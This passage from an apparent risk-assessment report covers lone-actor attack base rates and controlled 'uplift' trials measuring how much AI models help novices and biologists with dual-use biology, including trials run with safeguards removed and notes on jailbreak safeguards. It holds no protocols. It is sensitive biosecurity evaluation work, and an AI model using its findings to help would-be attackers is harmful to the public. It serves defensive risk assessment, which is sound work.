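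Lone actors also differ in whom they tell. RUSI (2016), a British defence research institute, found that 45% of the disclosures by religiously inspired lone actors went to friends or family, against 18% of those by right-wing ones, who more often posted online. A warning posted online has to be picked out from many empty threats. If 1,000 people in a million voice violent intentions in a year, 0.07 in a million carry out or seriously plot an attack (the crude American rate calculated earlier), and 80% of those announce it, there would be one real plotter for about every 18,000 people making threats. Because attackers are so rare, a trait that nearly all of them share may still be useless for finding them if many other people have it too. This is why *The Base Rate Study* compared lone-actor terrorists with a sample of the general population.

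Smith, Roberts and colleagues (2014) found in *Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States* that lone actors made up 6% of the terrorists in their data but accounted for 65 of the 264 incidents. Investigators may have years to notice a lone actor. On average, lone actors avoided arrest for more than 1,900 days after their first act of preparation, compared with 370 days for members of groups. But they left fewer traces, with about 2.5 known preparatory acts per incident, compared with 8.4 for groups. If each act had an independent 5% chance of alerting the police, the police would learn of 12% of lone actors' plots and 35% of group plots.

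The 1,900-day average is based on only about 20 lone actors, 6% of the 314 people in the study, which covers people charged in federal cases. It measures the time until arrest, not until the attack, so for a serial bomber like Ted Kaczynski, who was active for 17 years, most of the period comes after the first attack. Smith and colleagues found no difference in planning time between lone actors and groups. The average is therefore evidence that lone actors are hard to catch, but much weaker evidence that an individual could work undisturbed for five years on a first weapon.

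### Choosing a reference class

There is no record of how many people would try to cause an epidemic. An assessor has to choose a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to supply a frequency, and the choice can change the estimated intent rate by orders of magnitude. Righetti collected several candidate reference classes to estimate the share of people who would make a serious effort lasting at least a month. The rates below are calculated from his counts.

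| Reference class | Events | Population | Rate per million people a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots | 6 attempts, 1970–2024 | 333,000 pilots | 0.3 |
| US mass shootings | 845, 1976–2018 | 250 million adults | 0.08 |
| US mass shootings in public | 158, 1976–2018 | 250 million adults | 0.015 |
| Plots by graduates with biological agents other than toxins | About 6.5, 1993–2024 | 21 million science graduates | 0.01 |
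| Plots to assassinate a US president | 32 since the Second World War | 175 million adults on average | 0.002 |
| Americans acting on extreme beliefs | About 0.1 a year (estimated) | 210 million adults | 0.0005 |

Among 20 million people, the pilots' rate would mean nearly seven attempts a year and the rate from extreme beliefs about one a century.

A small error can change an estimate as much as the choice of reference class. Righetti's summary gives the assassination rate as 32 per 400 million people a year, or roughly 0.1 per million, but his appendix, which shows the calculation, gives one per 400 million. The arithmetic supports the appendix, so the rate in the summary is about 32 times too high.

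The number of plots by graduates is partly a judgement, because the attackers' education is unknown in about half the cases. Righetti found 13 plots with agents other than toxins and assumed that half of the plotters had degrees. Rose Hadshar separately reviewed organisations that had pursued CBRN weapons to assess which would have wanted a pandemic agent if biology had made one feasible. She counted Aum as a strong case and six others as possible, and put the expected number of relevant cases between 1970 and 2024 at about 2.5. That gives 0.002 per million, a fifth of the rate based on the plots.

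Righetti's estimate from beliefs starts with about 330,000 Americans who, judging by the sizes of online communities, hold a misanthropic, apocalyptic or radical environmental belief whose extreme version could justify an epidemic. He estimated that about 27,000 of them hold the extreme version. Based on extremists in other movements, he estimated that between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 6,000 of those people would act each year, and he assumed that between 10% and 50% of attempts would involve a pandemic. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.1 such attempts a year, with a 90% range from 0.006 to 1.7.

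Much of that range depends on what counts as acting on a belief. Among American Muslims who told pollsters that suicide bombing could be justified, about 1 in 6,000 a year joined a foreign jihadist group, but only about 1 in 115,000 carried out an attack in the United States. It isn't clear that either rate is the right one for estimating how many people would spend months working in a makeshift laboratory.

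The classes also differ in how hard the act was. A pilot who decides to crash already has the aircraft and needs only minutes. The people in the CBRN records faced months of work with a poor chance of success, and the records leave out anyone who was put off by the difficulty. They therefore measure how many people will try something that looks very hard. Schuurman and colleagues argue that people rarely stay motivated to attack unless they believe they can carry it out, and suggest that this belief may matter even more than they had assumed. If AI made a biological attack look feasible, the intent rate could rise along with the success rate, and the historical rate would then underestimate intent.

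The rise might also be small. Most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible, and guns and bombs already suit those who want attention or revenge. Past attacks and plots cannot show whether it would be, because weapons that could start an epidemic have never looked easy to make.

### What zero events prove

Nobody has a record of a lone actor deliberately causing an epidemic. Suppose that a kind of attack has not happened in 50 years, and that its yearly probability, p, was the same throughout. The chance of 50 quiet years in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest probability that the record leaves standing at 95% confidence:

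p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

Fifty years without an attack are compatible with a yearly risk of almost 6%. If the risk were any higher, a quiet period that long would occur less than one time in twenty. Dividing three by the number of quiet years gives an approximation of this upper limit. By that rule, it would take about 300 quiet years to bring the limit down to 1% a year, and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%.

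The 6% is an upper limit, not a best estimate. An assessor who starts by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely will have an average estimate of 1 in 52, or about 1.9%, after 50 years without an event. One who starts out confident that the risk is near 1 in 1,000 will hardly change that estimate. Most of the difference comes from their starting beliefs, which is a good reason for assessors to state them.

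The calculation also assumes constant conditions. If AI systems have changed what individuals can do in the past three years, only those years are direct evidence of the new risk, and three years without an attack are not enough on their own to rule out a yearly probability of 63%. Few people would believe a figure that high, because the earlier record and the difficulty of carrying out an attack are still evidence for a lower one. But the long absence of attacks is much better evidence about the risk without AI than about how much AI has changed it.

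The same reasoning applies to success rates. If 13 people made serious attempts and all of them failed, the true chance of success could still be as high as about 21%.

### Plots that nobody recorded

Public records miss many plots, particularly those that the police stopped early or the plotters abandoned. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, which is over 30 times the rate of public incidents. Their figure is an opinion rather than a count, but cases could be missing from public records because police forces have no general duty to report them and may choose not to publicise them.

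Binder's team used only public sources and had to go back through earlier years for cases that had come to light late, so the most recent counts are likely to grow. All 22 events attributed to anti-abortion extremists were attacks, probably because the sources also missed failed plots rather than because nobody in the movement ever gave up a plan or was caught before acting.

When failed attempts go unrecorded, the recorded intent rate is too low and the recorded success rate is too high. If every successful attack becomes public, these errors cancel and the baseline is correct. They may not cancel when an assessor estimates the effect of AI. Suppose there is one successful attack every ten years. That could result from 0.3 attempts a year with a 33% chance of success, or from ten attempts a year with a 1% chance. If AI raises the chance of success by ten percentage points, it adds 0.03 successful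 attacks a year in the first case and one a year in the second. If AI doubles the chance of success, it adds 0.1 a year in both cases. The number of hidden failures therefore matters most when AI raises the least competent attackers' chance of success by a fixed number of percentage points.

It also matters why they failed. AI advice on technique would not have helped a plotter whose brother called the police.

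Stings raise a related difficulty. Hamm and Spaaij excluded them because an informant or undercover agent took part, so the suspect was not acting alone. But a suspect who goes ahead once an undercover agent offers the means has shown an intent that might otherwise have come to nothing, which is close to what someone assessing AI risk wants to know. The agent may also have encouraged that intent. Including the 15 stings raises the count of American cases since 2001 from 45 to 60, and there is no neutral way to decide how many of the stings to include.

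### Waves and imitation

The Maryland database records an average of about 17 events a year, but no more than ten in any year since 2017. Attacks surged with Aum in the early 1990s, with al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and with Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. At least 43% of all attacks took place during an active insurgency. An assessor interested in lone actors in a peaceful country could reasonably exclude those attacks, leaving a much smaller sample.

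Attacks that belong to one campaign are not independent pieces of evidence. Chinese authorities reported 22 events by a single group in 1998 and only two others in the entire 35 years. Counting these as 22 separate decisions to pursue CBRN weapons would make the intent rate look both higher and more certain than it is. (The near silence in the other years probably also says something about Chinese reporting.)

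Lone-actor attacks also come in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and people without group connections carried out about half of them, according to Righetti. Hamm and Spaaij found evidence of copying in a third of their cases, although they had not set out to study imitation. The first successful attack of a new kind could therefore lead more people to intend similar ones. Publicity alone may not have this effect. COVID-19 showed the world what an epidemic can do, yet it does not seem to have made biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or Islamic State. Individuals may respond differently, and some extremists have already experimented with AI.

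A recent count is a better guide to the next year or two than the average since 1990, provided the assessor allows for a new surge. Dropping the earlier surges would be a mistake when a decision's effects will last longer than that.

### Why average deaths can mislead

The 284 attacks and attempted attacks in the Maryland database caused 546 known deaths, an average of about two each. One more attack that killed 10,000 people would raise the average to 37. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very large events, though rare, are common enough to dominate the total.

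American lone actors show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Between 2001 and 2013, the 45 attackers studied by Hamm and Spaaij killed 55 people, and three of the attackers caused 25 of those deaths. Hamm and Spaaij concluded that lone-actor terrorism was not becoming more lethal. Three years after their data ended, Omar Mateen killed 49 people in one night, almost as many as the 45 attackers had killed in 13 years. Their conclusion was a fair reading of the data, but trends in deaths are unreliable when a single attack can change them so much.

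Comparisons between kinds of attacker have the same problem. Schuurman and colleagues cite averages of 0.62 deaths per attack for lone actors and about 1.6 for groups. But the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security judged in 2022 that lone actors were the most lethal domestic extremist threat in the United States, and CNA (2025), an American research organisation, says research supports that judgement. Both findings can be right, because the place, the period and the availability of guns affect the figures.

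*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) found that deaths in terrorist attacks worldwide approximately follow a power law. Above a minimum of roughly ten deaths, the chance that an attack kills at least x people is proportional to x^(−1.4). Attacks that kill at least 100 people are therefore about 25 times as rare as attacks that kill at least 10. Large attacks have no typical size. With this exponent, the average death toll is 3.5 times the cut-off the assessor chooses, so it is 35 for attacks that kill at least 10 people and 3,500 for attacks that kill at least 1,000.

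The probability of the deadliest attacks is also hard to estimate, because few have occurred. Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated an 11% to 35% chance that the period since 1968 would contain at least one attack as deadly as that of 11 September 2001. That range spans a factor of about three, even with thousands of attacks on record.

Epidemics have a far longer tail. Righetti, citing Marani and colleagues (2021), reports that deaths in past epidemics follow a Pareto distribution, the standard form of a power law, but that the frequency falls off faster above about a million deaths. The average depends heavily on where this faster decline begins. As an invented example, suppose that the chance of an epidemic killing at least x people is proportional to x^(−0.5), with a hard upper limit on deaths.

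| Smallest epidemic counted | Upper limit | Median deaths | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | 33,000 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 38,000 | 320,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 39,000 | 1 million |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 380,000 | 3.2 million |

Raising the limit from 1 million to 100 million barely changes the median but multiplies the average by ten. Nearly all the added deaths come from epidemics that a short record would probably not contain, so the average of a small sample will usually be too low. Past epidemics were also mostly natural, and someone who releases a virus on purpose might choose a more dangerous strain than those that arose naturally, or might produce one that hardly spreads.

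The average death toll has to use the same lower cut-off as the frequency estimate. Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. In this example, an assessor who estimated how often an attack would pass that threshold, but averaged deaths only over epidemics that killed at least 100,000, would overstate the expected loss about threefold.

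## Controlled trials of how much AI helps

Past attacks show roughly how often people try and fail without AI. To estimate what AI changes, an assessor needs to compare people who have it with similar people who don't. An experiment that does this is called an uplift trial. A model's test scores are a poor substitute. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them.

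### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit volunteers, assign them at random to work with or without AI, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or motivated than people who don't. In a large trial, chance spreads such differences fairly evenly between the groups.

The studies define "novice" differently. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) included people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. Four fifths of its volunteers were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, required at least one college course in a relevant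 life science but excluded anyone who had completed a biology degree. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. These employees are probably better at following technical instructions than most novices.

The control group normally gets ordinary internet access. Hong and colleagues blocked every known AI tool for this group, including AI summaries in search results. Participants could read discussion forums but not post on them or ask anyone for help. This design measures how much AI as a whole contributes. To measure what one new model adds, researchers would have to give the control group an older model.

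Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. Hong and colleagues used five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus and materials that could not be combined into anything dangerous. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked people to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The task must be neither too easy nor too hard. If nearly everyone in the control group succeeds, AI can add almost nothing, and if nearly everyone in both groups fails, the trial will miss any help that AI gave at the earlier steps.

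Researchers must also decide whether to switch off the safeguards. AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block such requests. A trial with safeguards on measures how much the public product helps participants, who may or may not get around the safeguards, while a trial with them off measures how much the model could help if the safeguards failed. Hong and colleagues used models without classifiers.

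*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) left the safeguards on and reported that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past them. This figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote, so it includes people who didn't mention the safeguards. A test question about virology also looks more innocent than a request for help with an attack.

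### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of novices doing laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial gave 77 of them AI and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. The AI group used the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and gained access to GPT-5 about three quarters of the way through. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

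The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether participants completed a core workflow of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the harmless virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
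| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Estimate for a "typical" task, all tasks pooled | – | – | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

Slightly fewer people finished the workflow with AI than without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. A larger share of AI users succeeded at growing cells, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059), but met it among people who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025). The researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of the tasks and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would still be about 19%.

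Because there were so few completions, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. It gave a 1.42-fold increase in success at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. For the core workflow, the model's estimate was a 1.32-fold increase, even though fewer participants completed it with AI than without. This is because the estimate is partly based on results from the other tasks, which is reasonable if AI helps with all of them to a similar degree, but less so if it helps with one and hinders another.

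AI may help more with some tasks than others. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong answers when analysing DNA sequences or recommending materials for assembling them. AI users first requested materials earlier than the control group did, but asked for the right ones about as often.

AI users did get further through the work. A larger share of the AI group than of the control group succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and the estimated probability that AI helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. The 22 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, but they are still better evidence of some benefit than the final completions are.

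Volunteers in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. AI users sent 23 prompts a day on average, but those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What nine completions can rule out

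Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core workflow. Specialists and superforecasters surveyed separately expected 12% and 27%. The work was much harder than any of them thought, and only nine people finished.

Given the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%. So the trial would probably have missed the effect if AI had nearly doubled the share of people who could finish. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for a significant result.

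The trial does rule out some larger effects. Four completions out of 77 are compatible with a true rate of between about 2% and 13%. This is strong evidence that most novices could not complete such a workflow in eight weeks with the models of mid-2025, even in a well-stocked laboratory, but weak evidence about whether AI doubled a small completion rate. Five people with almost no laboratory experience, 6.6% of the group without AI, also completed the work. Even a small increase can matter for risk assessment, because a rise from 6.6% to 12% among a million similar novices would enable more than 50,000 additional people to finish.

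A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that rise would need more than 300 people in each group. At 156 hours per person, they would spend around 100,000 hours in the laboratory. A trial that tracks intermediate steps can be smaller because even people who fail provide information, but an assessor has to judge how much partial progress would help an attacker.

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a much smaller trial, with ten people. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1, a model from 2024, completed the task at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur about a quarter of the time. With one success in the control group, all five AI users would have had to succeed for the result to be statistically significant. After a second attempt, four of the AI users had succeeded. The paper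 reports three successes in the control group, but its description of the two attempts adds up to two. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the difference between the groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that significance testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer to record in detail how AI helps and where it fails. In an early version of their study, a ChatGPT model that could process video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Observations like this help explain why a model with excellent scores may be of limited use at a laboratory bench. But an assessor who needs a number for a risk chain can't get one from such observations. Trials of ten people can't supply it either, which is a reason to run larger trials or take more measurements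 per person rather than give up on estimating the effect.

### Why AI helps more on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with models of the same generation. They gave 57 novices eight sets of biology tasks done entirely on a computer, some of which took up to 13 hours. Ten participants had no scientific background and answered many questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had a scientific background and could program, and each typically did one long task under one condition.

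AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to about 17%, or about 3.4 times. The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the number of successes for each failure. The odds ratio for growing cells in Hong and colleagues' trial is about 1.8. A success rate that starts at 55% cannot double, so comparing simple ratios exaggerates the difference between the two studies, but a considerable gap remains between their odds ratios.

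Much of the difference between written tests and laboratory work probably comes from what the novice has to do with the model's answer. On a written test, a novice can simply copy it. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model alone scored 49%, human experts without AI scored 33%, and novices with AI scored 25%, so the novices would often have done better to submit the model's answers unchanged. In a laboratory, novices have to keep samples sterile themselves, and a model can identify dying cells in a dish only if the novice knows to show it a picture. In the laboratory trial, 40% of AI users never uploaded an image.

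Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory than in a test, where a wrong answer loses one mark. A wrong choice of material can waste days and leave a beginner with no idea what went wrong. Experts can often spot a bad suggestion, and Hong and colleagues think this may be one reason tests written by experts overstate what novices gain.

AI did not raise scores on one long virology task in the computer study, where people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. Everyone had been given the scientific paper on which the task was based, so the control group did not have to search for it. AI may therefore have helped on other tasks mainly by finding the right information. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

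Zhang and colleagues had expert averages for four tests, and the novices with AI beat the average on three of them. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Their scores help gauge how hard the questions were, but the comparison does not mean that a novice with a chatbot could replace an expert at work.

Writing a laboratory plan falls between answering questions and carrying out the work. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, which covers the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The institute also reported that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. However, some novices in the Cambridge trial succeeded without AI, so that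 finding does not show how much the model helped.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, likewise suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. A poor test score is therefore a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous, as Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out.

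The gap between the practice task and the real one should be smaller for computer crime, because both take place on a computer. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute, reports a randomised trial in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Practice challenges still leave out much of what a criminal has to do, such as collecting the money without being identified.

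### Written plans and trained biologists

The earliest controlled trials tested planning only. RAND, an American research organisation, assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Its 2024 report found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (P = 0.64). OpenAI's 2024 trial compared people with and without GPT-4, using 50 experts and 50 students, and found at most a mild benefit, which was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Gupta and colleagues, who summarise both trials, note that RAND's models dated from the summer of 2023. The results are now mainly of historical interest, and even at the time RAND's 15 teams were too few to rule out a moderate effect.

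By 2025 the results had begun to change. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to the comparison by Gupta and colleagues. The groups were small, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a higher chance of success. For example, if a plan has ten essential parts and the average number that are right rises from two to five, the score is 2.5 times as high but the plan still fails.

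In its later trials, Anthropic counts fatal errors directly. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the results of the model's safety tests, describes one such trial. Biologists with PhD-level training but no expertise in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

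Plans by the 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures and were significantly better than those of a control group of six who had only the internet. Even the best plan had two critical failures, so none would have worked as written. Ten biologists who used the slightly older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while ten who used the still older Opus 4.5 in a previous trial averaged 5.6. Opus 4.6 was probably not worse than Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with ten people per group, a few weak plans can move the average. Differences between successive models are therefore hard to measure in trials this small.

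The model also wrote five plans by itself, which averaged 4.0 critical failures. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, people working with the model did not clearly do better than the model alone, although here the people were trained biologists. Anthropic stresses that a large gap would remain between a perfect plan and its execution, because the procedure is difficult even for experts.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, whose system card appeared in June 2026, with six two-person teams. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models and had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, and Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model cancelled out the difference in specialist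 knowledge.

The result fits that explanation, but six teams are very few. If every team had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five. No team worked without AI, so nobody knows how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If that is even roughly right, AI's effect on speed may be larger than its effect on quality. Most uplift trials are not designed to measure time saved.

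In a separate exercise, five three-person teams used Mythos 5 to develop catastrophic biological scenarios. The teams reported moderate to high uplift for most stages, but scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. Participants' opinions of how much AI helped them are weak evidence, as the laboratory trial showed when the two groups' opinions of AI moved in opposite directions.

The largest planning trial so far covers all four kinds of unconventional weapon. Gupta and colleagues, who published their results in July 2026, collected plans from 527 participants to test an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released. Some participants wrote a plan without the model, some wrote one with it, and some wrote one without it and then revised it with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

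The study counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the scoring range, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the uplift for radiological weapons met this standard, and biological weapons gave the least cause for concern. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the limits in a repeat test.

The triple requirement protects against false alarms but makes real effects easier to miss. If a trial had an 80% chance of detecting each of two independent effects, it would detect both only 64% of the time. "No material uplift" in biology therefore means that the model did not pass a demanding test, and it may still provide some smaller benefit. Because the model is unnamed, readers also cannot tell how it compares with Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which were published at around the same time.

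### Can volunteers stand in for attackers?

An attacker would face obstacles that the Cambridge volunteers did not. The volunteers had a working laboratory, a stock of materials and no reason to hide. They did each task separately and never had to use the product of one in the next. Hong and colleagues say that the results cannot show whether participants could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project independently. Real materials would also be dangerous to the attacker. These differences suggest that a novice attacker would succeed less often than the volunteers did.

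Other differences suggest the opposite. The volunteers received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, and could not study at home. Their 156 hours amount to about four weeks of full-time work, whereas a determined attacker might continue for a year or more. They had four hours of training in using AI, but someone with a strong motive could learn to use it much better. People who attempt an attack may also be unusually persistent or able, and the average result for ordinary students is weak evidence of how such people would perform.

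How long people persist affects how much AI helps them, as well as their chance of success. Suppose a novice has a 6% chance of finishing in any eight-week period without AI and a 12% chance with it. An eight-week trial would show a twofold effect. If each period were a fresh chance, 55% would have finished without AI after two years and 81% with it, shrinking the effect to about 1.5-fold. But if AI gets people past an obstacle they would never overcome alone, the gap would stay wide however long they continued. The Cambridge trial was too short to distinguish a model that only speeds people up from one that lets them do something new.

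Gupta and colleagues tried to make participants think like attackers by giving each one a fixed budget and a page about an invented person's life and motives. In the biological scenario, the person was a lone man with $7,500. This method keeps the plans financially realistic, but it can't reproduce an attacker's willingness to spend months on a project that might fail or lead to prison.

Novices may also not be the right people to study. Gupta and colleagues exclude experts, arguing that they can already plan an attack without a model's help. But an expert in one field may lack a skill from another, and supplying that skill could matter more than moving a novice from the second step to the fourth. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. Anthropic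 found in its chemical tests of Mythos 5 that the model gave more help to users with more expertise. If skilled people are also the most likely to finish every step, a modest benefit to them could add more risk than a large benefit to beginners.

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested how much AI helps trained biologists. Trials with trained biologists have assessed only written plans, and the laboratory trials that describe their participants used novices. A laboratory trial with experts would need a different measure of success, because experts might complete the harmless task even without AI. Researchers could measure how long the work takes, or recruit experts from a neighbouring field and test whether AI lets them do what a specialist can.

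The laboratory evidence is also getting old. The Cambridge trial covers models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case, particularly if people connect models to tools that automate laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues' July 2026 list of human trials contains no later laboratory trial. For 2026 models, an assessor has to combine recent results from written plans with an older estimate of how much of AI's help is lost when people carry out a plan in the laboratory, and that loss may have changed.

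## What experts and forecasters estimate

Laboratory trials cannot measure how many people want to start an epidemic, and there is no record of a lone actor deliberately causing one. An assessor who still needs a probability has to ask people for it, and expert elicitation is a structured way to do so. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2022) describes its use when data are absent or uninformative but someone must still make a critical decision. Estimates that look like simple counts also depend on judgement. The intent rates from Righetti's reference classes differ by a factor of 600, and no dataset can show which class is right.

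### From private guesses to a group estimate

One such procedure is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Hemming describes in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. A facilitator recruits a diverse group of experts, who each investigate the question alone and submit a private, anonymous estimate. The facilitator combines the estimates, shows the experts how their answers compare, and leads a discussion of their reasons. Each expert then makes a second anonymous estimate, without having to agree with the others, and the facilitator aggregates these, often by taking the average.

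*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* recommends asking experts for the lowest plausible value, then the highest plausible value, then their best guess, and finally how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. Starting with the limits makes experts consider evidence in both directions before they commit to a best guess.

The discussion is meant to show whether experts disagree because some misread the question or because some have information the others lack, which an average of their first answers would hide. In an invented example, five experts estimate how many people a year attempt a certain attack, and answer 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 10 and 12, for an average of 4.6. They then learn that the two with high answers counted threats posted online. Those two revise their answers to 0.4 and 0.6, and the average falls to 0.4. If the two had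 instead known of police cases that never became public, the other three should have raised their estimates.

Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They had 76 participants in eight groups estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef, and scored the answers once the outcomes were known. A group's pooled judgement almost always scored better than its members' individual judgements. This is good evidence for the procedure, but it comes from questions where experts had relevant data and the researchers could check the answers.

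Where evidence is thin, even a good procedure may not reduce disagreement. *Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie, 2015) reported on 59 American specialists who took part in a Delphi study, a method that uses repeated rounds of anonymous questions. After two rounds, they still disagreed widely about the chance of a large biological attack within ten years, but they thought terrorists and other non-state attackers were significantly more likely than states to use biological weapons.

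### The 2025 survey on AI and epidemics

The largest survey on AI and biological risk is *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), by Bridget Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. Respondents then answered it again for each of 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, assuming tests had shown that capability by early 2026.

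| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the safeguards in the last row include keeping the leading models proprietary and protecting them against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Companies that sell synthetic DNA would also have to check customers and orders. By these medians, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds. That estimate assumes that the measures work and that governments enforce them, so it offers little reassurance where developers publish their models for anyone to download.

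The second row is oddly higher than the third, even though doing well on a written test is a much weaker achievement than enabling half of all non-experts to make a live virus. The gap between the medians is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the respondents apparently did not distinguish much between a model's score and what people can do with its help. The Cambridge laboratory trial later showed how large that difference can be.

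The question also covers epidemics caused by states or large organisations, and in a later survey the institute explicitly counted laboratory accidents as human-caused. The 0.3% estimate would therefore be the wrong figure to use in a model of lone attackers.

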